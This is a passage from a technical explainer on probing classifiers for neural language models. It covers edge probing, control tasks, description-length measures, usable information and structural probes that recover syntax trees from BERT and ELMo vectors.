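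The same LSTM with random weights scored 89.2% on tense. On the odd-word task it scored 73.3%, compared with 73.2% after training on translation and 54.2% for averaged word vectors. The architecture alone was evidently enough for a probe to detect some differences between sentences. Training helped on other tasks, raising accuracy from 85.8% to 90.3% on the number of the subject and from 46.2% to 51.7% on tree depth.

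### Edge probing

When a probe predicts a property from a sentence vector, it is hard to tell which words the information came from. Edge probing, a method from Tenney and colleagues, instead tests labels on individual spans of text or on the link between two spans. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", for instance, the probe predicts whether "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing. It receives only the vectors for the tokens in those two spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

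Spans vary in length, so the probe first pools each one into a single vector. If $h_k$ is the encoder's vector for token $k$, and the matrix $A$ and vector $u$ are learned, the pooled vector for span $s$ is essentially

$$r_s = \sum_{k \in s} a_k\, A h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(u \cdot A h_k)}{\sum_{j \in s} \exp(u \cdot A h_j)}$$

For "strawberry ice cream", weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would give a vector that mostly reflects "cream". The probe joins the two pooled vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network, which makes a yes-or-no prediction for each possible label.

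Tenney and colleagues covered eight kinds of task, with two datasets each for coreference and proto-roles. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, and proto-roles are finer properties, such as whether the person doing something was aware of it. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-large, first from its token embeddings and then from a learned mixture of all its layers.

| Task | Embeddings only | All layers | Gain |
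|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Phrase type | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Grammatical dependency | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Entity type | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles, core | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 |
| Semantic roles, non-core | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Coreference, Winograd puzzles | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
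| Proto-roles, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Relation between two things | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

They concluded that context helps mostly with syntax and less with meaning. The clearest evidence comes from semantic roles. Core roles, such as the doer and the thing acted on, are closely tied to syntax, while non-core roles include purpose and cause. Both score between 76 and 77 without context, but adding context improves core roles nearly twice as much. The small gains on proto-roles are also consistent with this conclusion.

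But the pattern is weaker for BERT than for the older models. BERT-large gains as much on ordinary coreference as on dependencies, and it gains most on identifying relations between things, a task meant to require semantic reasoning. Tenney and colleagues partly attribute the gain on relations to giveaway words, since "caused" in a sentence suggests a cause-and-effect relation. When they gave the baseline for ELMo an unordered list of the sentence's words, it closed more than 70% of its gap with ELMo on that task. The Winograd puzzles were designed so that such clues wouldn't help, but BERT-large's score on them varied from the mid-50s to the high 60s between runs.

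Two more controls, run only on ELMo, help show what "context" means here. A copy of ELMo with random weights above the word level produced a little under 30% of the average improvement. A baseline that could use one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap to the full model, so much of the benefit of context came from adjacent words. But ELMo also carried some information over longer distances. Its F1 on dependencies fell by only 7 points as the distance between the two words grew from zero to eight tokens, while the baselines' scores fell quickly.

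### The Holmes benchmark

Individual probing studies are hard to combine. López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, examined 160 papers and complained that most cover a single phenomenon or a few models and focus mainly on English. Waldis and colleagues found that researchers had tried 72% of all probing tasks on BERT but only 42% on RoBERTa.

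The Holmes benchmark applies linear probes to 208 English datasets that cover 66 linguistic phenomena. Across 59 models, scores were higher for word structure and syntax than for meaning, reasoning and discourse. Larger models generally did better. Encoders did better than decoders, and even decoders with 70 billion parameters did not represent words as stably as encoders with 110 million. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) used FlashHolmes, a version that needs about 3% of the computation, to compare small and compressed language models.

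Holmes takes its vectors from each model's last layer. This may put decoders at a disadvantage, because their last layer has to predict the next word, and each word's vector is computed without the words that follow it. Information missing from that vector might be readable from a middle layer or a later token. The result is good evidence about which final word vectors are more useful to a linear classifier, but weaker evidence about how much each model has learned about English.

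### Molecules instead of sentences

Labels for language are also imperfect. Conneau and colleagues took many of theirs from an automatic parser. One of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that between 84% and 88% of the labels were correct, depending on the task. On the task of identifying whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, only 88% were correct, yet an encoder trained to imitate the same parser scored 95.1%, so it had evidently learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

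Chemistry avoids this problem because software can check by rule whether a molecule contains a given group of atoms. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, studied encoders that learn to fill gaps in SMILES strings, which represent molecules as lines of text. They labelled molecules by which of 78 substructures they contained, then trained linear probes on the first token's vector at every layer of eight pretrained models and six with random weights.

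Pretraining generally made substructures easier for probes to identify, especially in the upper layers. Carboxylic acids, for example, became easier to identify in all eight models, though some substructures, including furan and thiophene, became harder in all of them. Probes could already identify rings very well from the first layer of the random models, probably because the notation writes the carbon atoms of an aromatic ring in lower case. Benzene is "c1ccccc1", while cyclohexane, a non-aromatic ring of six carbons, is "C1CCCCC1", so a probe that identifies benzene may only be detecting lower-case letters.

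Exact labels therefore remove one source of error, but they do not show that the encoder has learned the chemistry behind the label.

### From a score to a claim about the model

The step from "the probe scored 97%" to "the model encodes part of speech" depends on several premises:

1. The labels measure the property itself, and no simpler property predicts them almost as well. The tense task fails here, because the commonest tense in a sentence is nearly always the right answer.
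2. The probe does better on these vectors than on simpler ones. If the claim is that the model learned the property in training, the probe must also do better than on a random copy of the encoder. Rings in molecules fail this second comparison.
3. The probe read the property from the vectors instead of learning the task from its own training examples. Researchers check this with control tasks, which have random labels, and by measuring description length, which counts the cost of learning the probe.
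4. The result holds for other texts. Belinkov notes that researchers have rarely studied how the choice of probing dataset affects their conclusions.

If all of these conditions hold, the vectors encode the property in the narrow sense that a probe of this kind can predict it from them. People often make stronger claims, or confuse four claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present at all. In terms of information theory, the mutual information $I(z; f_l(x))$ is above zero, meaning that knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the label. But an encoder only processes its input, so it cannot add information about the label that the text lacked:

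$$I(z; f_l(x)) \le I(z; x)$$

An encoder that merely copied the sentence would preserve as much information about a property as any other encoder. BERT can put that information in a more convenient form, so the more interesting claim is usually that the property is easy to extract. How easy it is always depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data. Belinkov concludes that probes can support comparisons of how easily a property can be extracted, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend.

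A high probe score at layer 6 does not show that layer 6 computed the property. BERT's layers add to the vectors they receive, so layer 6 may be passing on something that layer 3 computed. Other layers and tokens may contain the same information.

Finally, a probe's score does not show that the model uses the property. Researchers train the probe after the encoder is finished, and the experiment does not involve the MLM head. Belinkov describes a study in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' vectors. Karnysheva and colleagues gave some of the chemical models further training on molecules that contained poorly encoded substructures. The probes improved, but predictions of how well molecules dissolve in fat did not necessarily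 improve. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the vectors and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can score low on a property that is present in the vectors, though some early studies took a low score to mean that the property was missing. Suppose, for example, that two numbers in a vector are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and the property is whether they match. The vector determines the answer, since the product of the two numbers is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. But a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

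When Liu, Gardner and colleagues probed ELMo, a linear probe scored only 29.4 at finding words that contain grammatical errors. Adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units raised this to 47.5, though the probe still received one word's vector at a time. On another task, naming the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the linear probe scored 67.5, the one with the hidden layer 78.8, and one with a small LSTM, which could combine the vectors of several words, 85.0. The LSTM probe had slightly fewer parameters than the one with the hidden layer, so its advantage did not come from size. Some of the information it used was probably spread over neighbouring words. The linear scores were therefore not an upper limit, although we cannot tell from these results how much of each larger probe's score reflects what ELMo encodes and how much reflects what the probe itself learned.

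Conneau and colleagues trained an LSTM to reproduce its input sentence, so its vector ought to have contained the sentence's words. Yet their probe could identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the same network with random weights. They suggested that the trained network might store words in a complex form that the probe could not easily read. The network may also have lost some words, because it learned from parliamentary debates and the test sentences came from novels.

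A probe can also miss a property that the model encodes if it is trained on the wrong vectors. Several of the chemical models follow RoBERTa's design, and RoBERTa's training does not directly shape the final vector of the opening token. Even if a probe cannot detect a substructure from that vector, one trained on the vectors of the substructure's atoms might.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) note that a pattern their probes failed to find might still be there, and that finding one did not show how BERT used it. Failure to find a property is stronger evidence that it is absent when several types of probe fail at every layer despite plenty of training data, and the same probes succeed on another encoder. Proving that it is absent, however, requires an argument from how the model works. For example, "play" has the same embedding at layer 0 in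 every sentence, so no probe could use that vector to tell the noun from the verb.

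## Whether the encoder or the probe supplies the answer

Probes learn from labelled examples, so a high score can come from the encoder's vectors, from the probe's own training, or from both. Suppose a probe correctly tags "penguin" as a noun. It may have detected something that the vector for "penguin" shares with the vectors for other nouns. Or the vector may only identify the word, and the probe may have memorised from its training examples that "penguin" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pointed out that a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input.

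### Scores from untrained encoders

One check is to run the same probe on an encoder with random weights, which often scores almost as well as the trained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained LSTM. A linear probe on its output identified the correct part of speech 96.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. When they added a hidden layer to the probe, the untrained network scored 97.1%, slightly above the 97.0% for ELMo's second layer.

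A random network scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it. The vector for "play" still differs from the vector for "chess", and it also differs between "the play" and "they play" because the LSTM mixes in the neighbouring words. A probe trained on nearly a million labelled words can learn to predict the labels from these differences.

This baseline is also only partly random, because its word vectors came from the trained ELMo. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all of GPT-2's weights in *Probing via Prompting*, the accuracy of a probe with a hidden layer fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. That is still far above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. They trained each probe on only one pass over the data, so longer training might have narrowed the gap between the original and reset models.

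Untrained encoders fall further behind trained ones when the task depends more on context. When a probe had to find each word's grammatical parent, it scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. Untrained encoders also fall behind when the probe has few training examples. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained encoders did almost equally well on part-of-speech tagging until the researchers cut the probe's training data.

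### Control tasks

A random encoder changes the vectors and keeps the task. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the vectors and replace the labels with random ones. For part of speech, they drew one of 45 tags for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often. The word then kept that tag everywhere. If "penguin" drew "past-tense verb", every "penguin" in the training and test sentences had that label. With $C(v)$ as the tag drawn for word $v$, the label of the $i$-th word $x_i$ in a sentence is

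$$y_i = C(x_i)$$

English grammar is no help with this task. A probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember which tag it drew, so the best it can do is to get every word it met in training right and guess the others. Selectivity compares this score with the score on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for the task of finding a word's grammatical parent. For each distinct word, they chose at random whether its parent would always be the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, using vectors from ELMo's first layer. The bilinear probe in the table is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, and scores each pair with a single matrix.

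| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical parent | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear part-of-speech probe has about 46,000 weights, and the one with a hidden layer has more than a million. The extra capacity raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real tags fell by 0.1 points, to 97.2%, while accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did little to improve the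 selectivity of probes with hidden layers.

The larger probe was better than the linear probe at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often wrongly tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe, unlike the linear one, could combine the clues that the word was part of a name and that it looked plural.

Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang argue that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. If so, the first layer's small lead is not good evidence that it represents part of speech better.

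All these figures come from ELMo, which is built from LSTMs. The warning about large probes should apply to BERT too, but a linear probe on BERT may not have a selectivity of 26.

### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that control tasks are too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it only ever has one label, so a lookup table is the ideal solution. They also asked why probes should lose credit for memorising, since people learn words partly by memorising them. But probing is meant to find out what the encoder has learned, and whatever the probe memorises from its labels is not evidence about that.

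Li and colleagues found a more serious problem. They trained a prefix of up to 200 vectors, placed before the input, that led GPT-2 itself to output the label, instead of training a separate classifier on GPT-2's vectors. They compared this method, which they called probing via prompting, with two ordinary probes.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
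|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting looks like the best method by the random-encoder test, because it learns almost nothing when GPT-2's weights are random, but it looks like the worst by selectivity. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Scores on random labels fell sharply for all three methods when they randomised GPT-2, whereas the assumption implies that the scores would not depend on which vectors the probe received.

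Hewitt and Liang's own results support this. Their probe with one hidden layer scored 95.5% on random tags using vectors from the untrained LSTM, and 88.2% using vectors from ELMo's second layer. A control task therefore measures how easily a particular probe can memorise tags from particular vectors. Low selectivity is still a useful warning that the probe could have memorised its answers, but it does not measure how much of the score on the real task came from the encoder.

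Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to design them for properties of whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied two decoders, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as they reasoned step by step. They took the hidden vector at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into another run, where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict from the vector whether the insertion would produce the correct answer.

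Vectors from early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore gave each position one fixed random label and, in a second control, shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LLaMA's probes averaged 0.84 on the real labels, 0.62 on the fixed random labels and 0.55 on the shuffled ones. Qwen's averaged 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. Position evidently explains only a small part of the result. However, one Qwen probe, for questions about causes, scored 0.52 on the real labels and slightly higher on the fixed random ones.

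### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more examples or weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort. In their thought experiment, Alice has a list of vectors and their correct labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, sending a label to which the probe assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a label with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014.

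But Bob does not start with the trained probe, so the total must also cover the cost of conveying it. Voita and Titov did this in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights $\theta$ directly:

$$L^{\mathrm{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a vector, $y_i$ is its label, $q_0$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $q$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length of the probe. A weight whose distribution is unchanged from $q_0$ adds nothing to it, while one that needs a precise and unexpected value adds a lot. The second term is the average code length of the labels.

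The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, from the same random starting point, and Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, blocks that end at items $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, and $\theta_i$ for the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, the length is

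$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

A uniform code treats all 45 possible tags as equally likely, so it uses $\log_2 45$, or about 5.49, bits per tag and 5,492 bits for 1,000 words. In this hypothetical example, one encoder's vectors show part of speech clearly and another's do not. The numbers of bits per tag after the first block are invented for illustration.

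| Words sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Clear vectors | Unclear vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 5.49 = 549 | 100 × 5.49 = 549 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 1 = 200 | 200 × 3 = 600 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.5 = 300 | 600 × 2 = 1,200 |
| Total bits | | 1,249 | 2,749 |

Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels. The code for the clear vectors is still less than half as long, because their probe learned the pattern earlier.

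Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, again on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. The real training set has 950,028 words, so a uniform code would take about 5,217 kbits (thousands of bits). The table gives accuracy and the length of the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kbits) | Code, random tags (kbits) |
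|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is expected because each word has a single vector at that layer and a single random tag, while its real tag can change with context. Yet the code for the random tags is 75% longer, since the probe has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of them and longer code in all ten.

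Accuracy also barely separated layers 1 and 2, and their order changed when Voita and Titov started the probe from different random weights, but the code for layer 2 was consistently longer. The variational code gave the same ranking and also removed unneeded probe units. From 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags at layer 1, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

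Code length also separates trained encoders from random ones more clearly than accuracy does, but not completely. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code lengths were 192 and 294 kbits. The word vectors alone needed 462 kbits, so adding context saved 270 kbits in the trained model and 168 kbits, or 62% as much, in the random one.

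The choice between the two codes can decide a close comparison. For coreference at ELMo's second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained model (55 against 65 kbits), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8 kbits).

### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues argued that the search for a suitably weak probe rests on a mistake about what probes measure. Write $T$ for the label, $R$ for the vector, $S$ for the sentence and $H$ for uncertainty in bits. Their argument runs as follows:

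1. Probing asks how much information the vectors carry about a property. The natural measure is mutual information, which in this notation is $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$.
2. A probe's expected loss in bits can never be lower than the uncertainty that remains, $H(T \mid R)$. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a minimum for $I(T;R)$, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however large it is.
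3. As noted earlier, an encoder cannot add information that the text lacked. This is the data-processing inequality: $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \le I(T;S)$.
4. BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, so in principle some function could recover the sentence from them. Applying the inequality to that function gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$.
5. The two quantities are therefore equal, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

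If this is right, a perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines its labels, which is a property of the language rather than of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues therefore called it a false dichotomy to ask, as Hewitt and Liang had, whether the encoder represents structure or the probe has learned the task.

The mathematics is sound. Premise 4 ignores the limited precision of computers, but this is unlikely to matter much. A vector of 768 32-bit numbers has $2^{24{,}576}$ possible values, while BERT's longest input can be filled with entries from its vocabulary in only about $2^{7{,}585}$ ways.

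Premise 1 is the weak point. Measured by mutual information, a fixed cipher that turns each sentence into gibberish would do as well as the trained BERT. So would a BERT with random weights, if it gave every sentence different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and concluded that researchers should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

They trained large probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. BERT's vectors cannot in theory contain less information than the word alone, but the estimate of part-of-speech information was lower for BERT than for fastText in six of the languages, because the probes had too little data to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

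For the labels of grammatical relations, BERT did better than fastText in all 11 languages, but Pimentel and colleagues stressed that its largest gain, in English, was only 12%. That percentage is a share of the total uncertainty, most of which comes from not knowing the words. FastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty about each English label and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

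### Information that a probe can use

A definition of ease was already available. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which Pimentel and colleagues mention as a possible exception to the lack of one, limits the predictor to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the uncertainty that remains for that family as the lowest average loss any member can reach:

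$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label $Y$ when it receives $X$. Usable information is the amount by which $X$ improves on receiving nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

In the earlier example, the vector holds two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. The mutual information is one bit, but the usable information for linear probes is zero. A linear probe can get three of the four combinations right, but if it gives those three confident probabilities, its loss on the fourth cancels the benefit. If a layer of the encoder adds a third number, the product of the first two, the mutual information is still one bit, but a linear probe can use the product,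 so the usable information rises from zero to one bit.

The data-processing inequality therefore holds for mutual information but not for usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that features in general create no new information but can make existing information more usable. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that usable information becomes mutual information again when the predictors are unrestricted. In that case, Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion holds.

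This answers their argument, but only by making every claim relative to a family of probes. Linear probes are a reasonable choice for BERT because its attention heads start by multiplying each vector by matrices, although its feed-forward networks are not linear. The definition also uses the best probe in the family, however hard that probe is to find. Voita and Titov's codes are longer when the probe is harder to find, so they are closer to the situation of a researcher with few labels.

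### How much data a probe needs

Probing datasets range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000, and small ones can make a real difference impossible to detect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed to choose the size from a small pilot study. Take the difference between two probes' scores in the pilot, halve it, and find how many training examples would keep each score within that margin of its best possible value. They used a standard bound from learning theory:

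$$\text{margin} = B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss (1 for accuracy), $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of classifiers the probe could learn. Zhu and colleagues set $|\mathcal{F}|$ to $2^{32}$ times the number of weights, since a computer stores each weight as one of $2^{32}$ values. But the weights can vary independently, so the count should be $2^{32}$ to the power of the number of weights. For a linear probe on 768 numbers, with a margin of five points and their $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$, the correction raises the required number of examples from about 38,000 to more than 13 million. Their recommended sizes therefore do not follow from the bound.

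Their experiments do not depend on the formula. They measured statistical power, the chance that a test detects a difference that exists, and aimed for at least 0.8. They needed more than 1,024 test sentences to distinguish multilingual BERT from GloVe on the tense of the main verb, and 4,096 were enough. On the task of spotting swapped words, 256 were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text.

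On the same swapped-word task, they also compared a linear probe on BERT with one that had a small hidden layer. The scores differed by about one point. Even with 16,384 test sentences and four times as many training sentences, they could not establish that the difference was real.

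## Syntax trees in the vector space

A part-of-speech probe classifies one word at a time, but grammar also links the words of a sentence into a tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the distances between BERT's word vectors match the distances between words in that tree. Their structural probe is a single matrix that transforms the vectors so that, if the hypothesis is right, words close in the tree end up close in space.

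### Turning a tree into distances

In a dependency tree, every word except the root is linked to the word it depends on, called its head. In "penguins eat small fish", the root is "eat", "penguins" and "fish" depend on "eat", and "small" depends on "fish". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The distance from "penguins" to "small" is three, because the path runs through "eat" and "fish". The distances between all pairs of words determine the shape of the tree, since two words are linked exactly when their distance is one.

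The probe multiplies the difference between two word vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these squared distances close to the tree distances $d_T$ for all pairs of words in a hand-parsed corpus:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \,\Big|$$

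Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. A sentence has $|s|^2$ pairs of words, so the division stops long sentences from dominating.

Suppose an encoder gave each word a vector of only three numbers: "penguins" (−1, 0, 5), "eat" (0, 0, 2), "small" (1, 1, 4) and "fish" (0, 1, 5). The third number might reflect meaning, since it is the same for the two animals. Suppose also that the trained $B$ keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

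| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance, original vectors | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguins – eat | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| eat – fish | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| small – fish | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| penguins – fish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| eat – small | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| penguins – small | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Only the last pair is wrong, by 2. The sum counts each pair in both directions, so the loss for this sentence is 2 × 2 / 16 = 0.25.

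Hewitt and Manning recover a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to add the shortest links first, skipping any that would close a loop. After $B$ is applied, this method links the three pairs at distance 1, which gives the correct tree. With the original vectors, it would link "penguins" to "fish", "small" to "fish" and "eat" to "small", and only one of those links is correct.

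Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. Part of the reason is that ordinary distances can't represent some trees exactly. If a verb has three dependents, each is one step from the verb and two steps from the others, so the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, each link can have its own direction at right angles to the others, and the squared lengths add up by Pythagoras' theorem. In the example, moving "small" to (0, 1, 1) in a third dimension would make its squared distance from "penguins" exactly 3.

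Distances alone do not show which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a separate matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector approximates its depth, the number of links between it and the root. The correct depths here are 0 for "eat", 1 for "penguins" and "fish", and 2 for "small". Since "fish" is deeper than "eat", it is the dependent in the link between them.

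### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. They compared BERT and ELMo with four baselines. One links each word to the next. The others apply the probe to ELMo's context-free word vectors, to averages of those vectors in which a word's weight halves with each step away, and to the output of an untrained LSTM that receives the same vectors. The table gives the percentage of the spanning tree's links that are correct, the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe finds the root.

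| Vectors | Correct links | Distance correlation | Correct root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order only | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| ELMo, averaged with neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

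Almost half of the links in English join neighbouring words, so 49% is a better baseline than zero. The untrained LSTM scores 11 points above that, mostly through simple departures from word order, and BERT-large scores another 23 points higher. Evidently, the probe cannot learn to parse from just any vectors that identify the words. But the 23 points do not isolate the effect of BERT's pretraining, because the untrained network has ELMo's architecture and word vectors.

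The transformation also needs few dimensions. For ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, accuracy stopped improving once $B$'s output had 64 or 128 dimensions. For BERT-base, a $B$ with 64 output dimensions has 49,152 weights.

The vectors embed syntax trees only approximately, although Hewitt and Manning concluded that they implicitly embed "entire syntax trees". A sentence of 20 words has 19 links, and at 82.5% accuracy the probe gets about three of them wrong. If errors were independent, it would get only about 3% of such trees entirely right. The actual share could be higher, because errors may cluster in hard sentences. There is good evidence that BERT's middle layers place words roughly according to the tree, but much weaker evidence that they contain a complete and correct parse.

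A linear map may also be the wrong kind of probe. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) extended the method to non-linear maps, and *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) cites a "Poincaré probe" that reconstructs trees from BERT better in hyperbolic space, where distances grow in a way that suits branching structures. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to parse more accurately from the same vectors, but they chose a simple probe to test one strict hypothesis about how the space is arranged.

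### Training the same matrix for a different goal

The result also depends on what the probe learns to predict. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix and the distance formula but replaced the loss with one from an ordinary dependency parser, the structured perceptron. For a sentence with correct tree $t$, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j) \;-\; \min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

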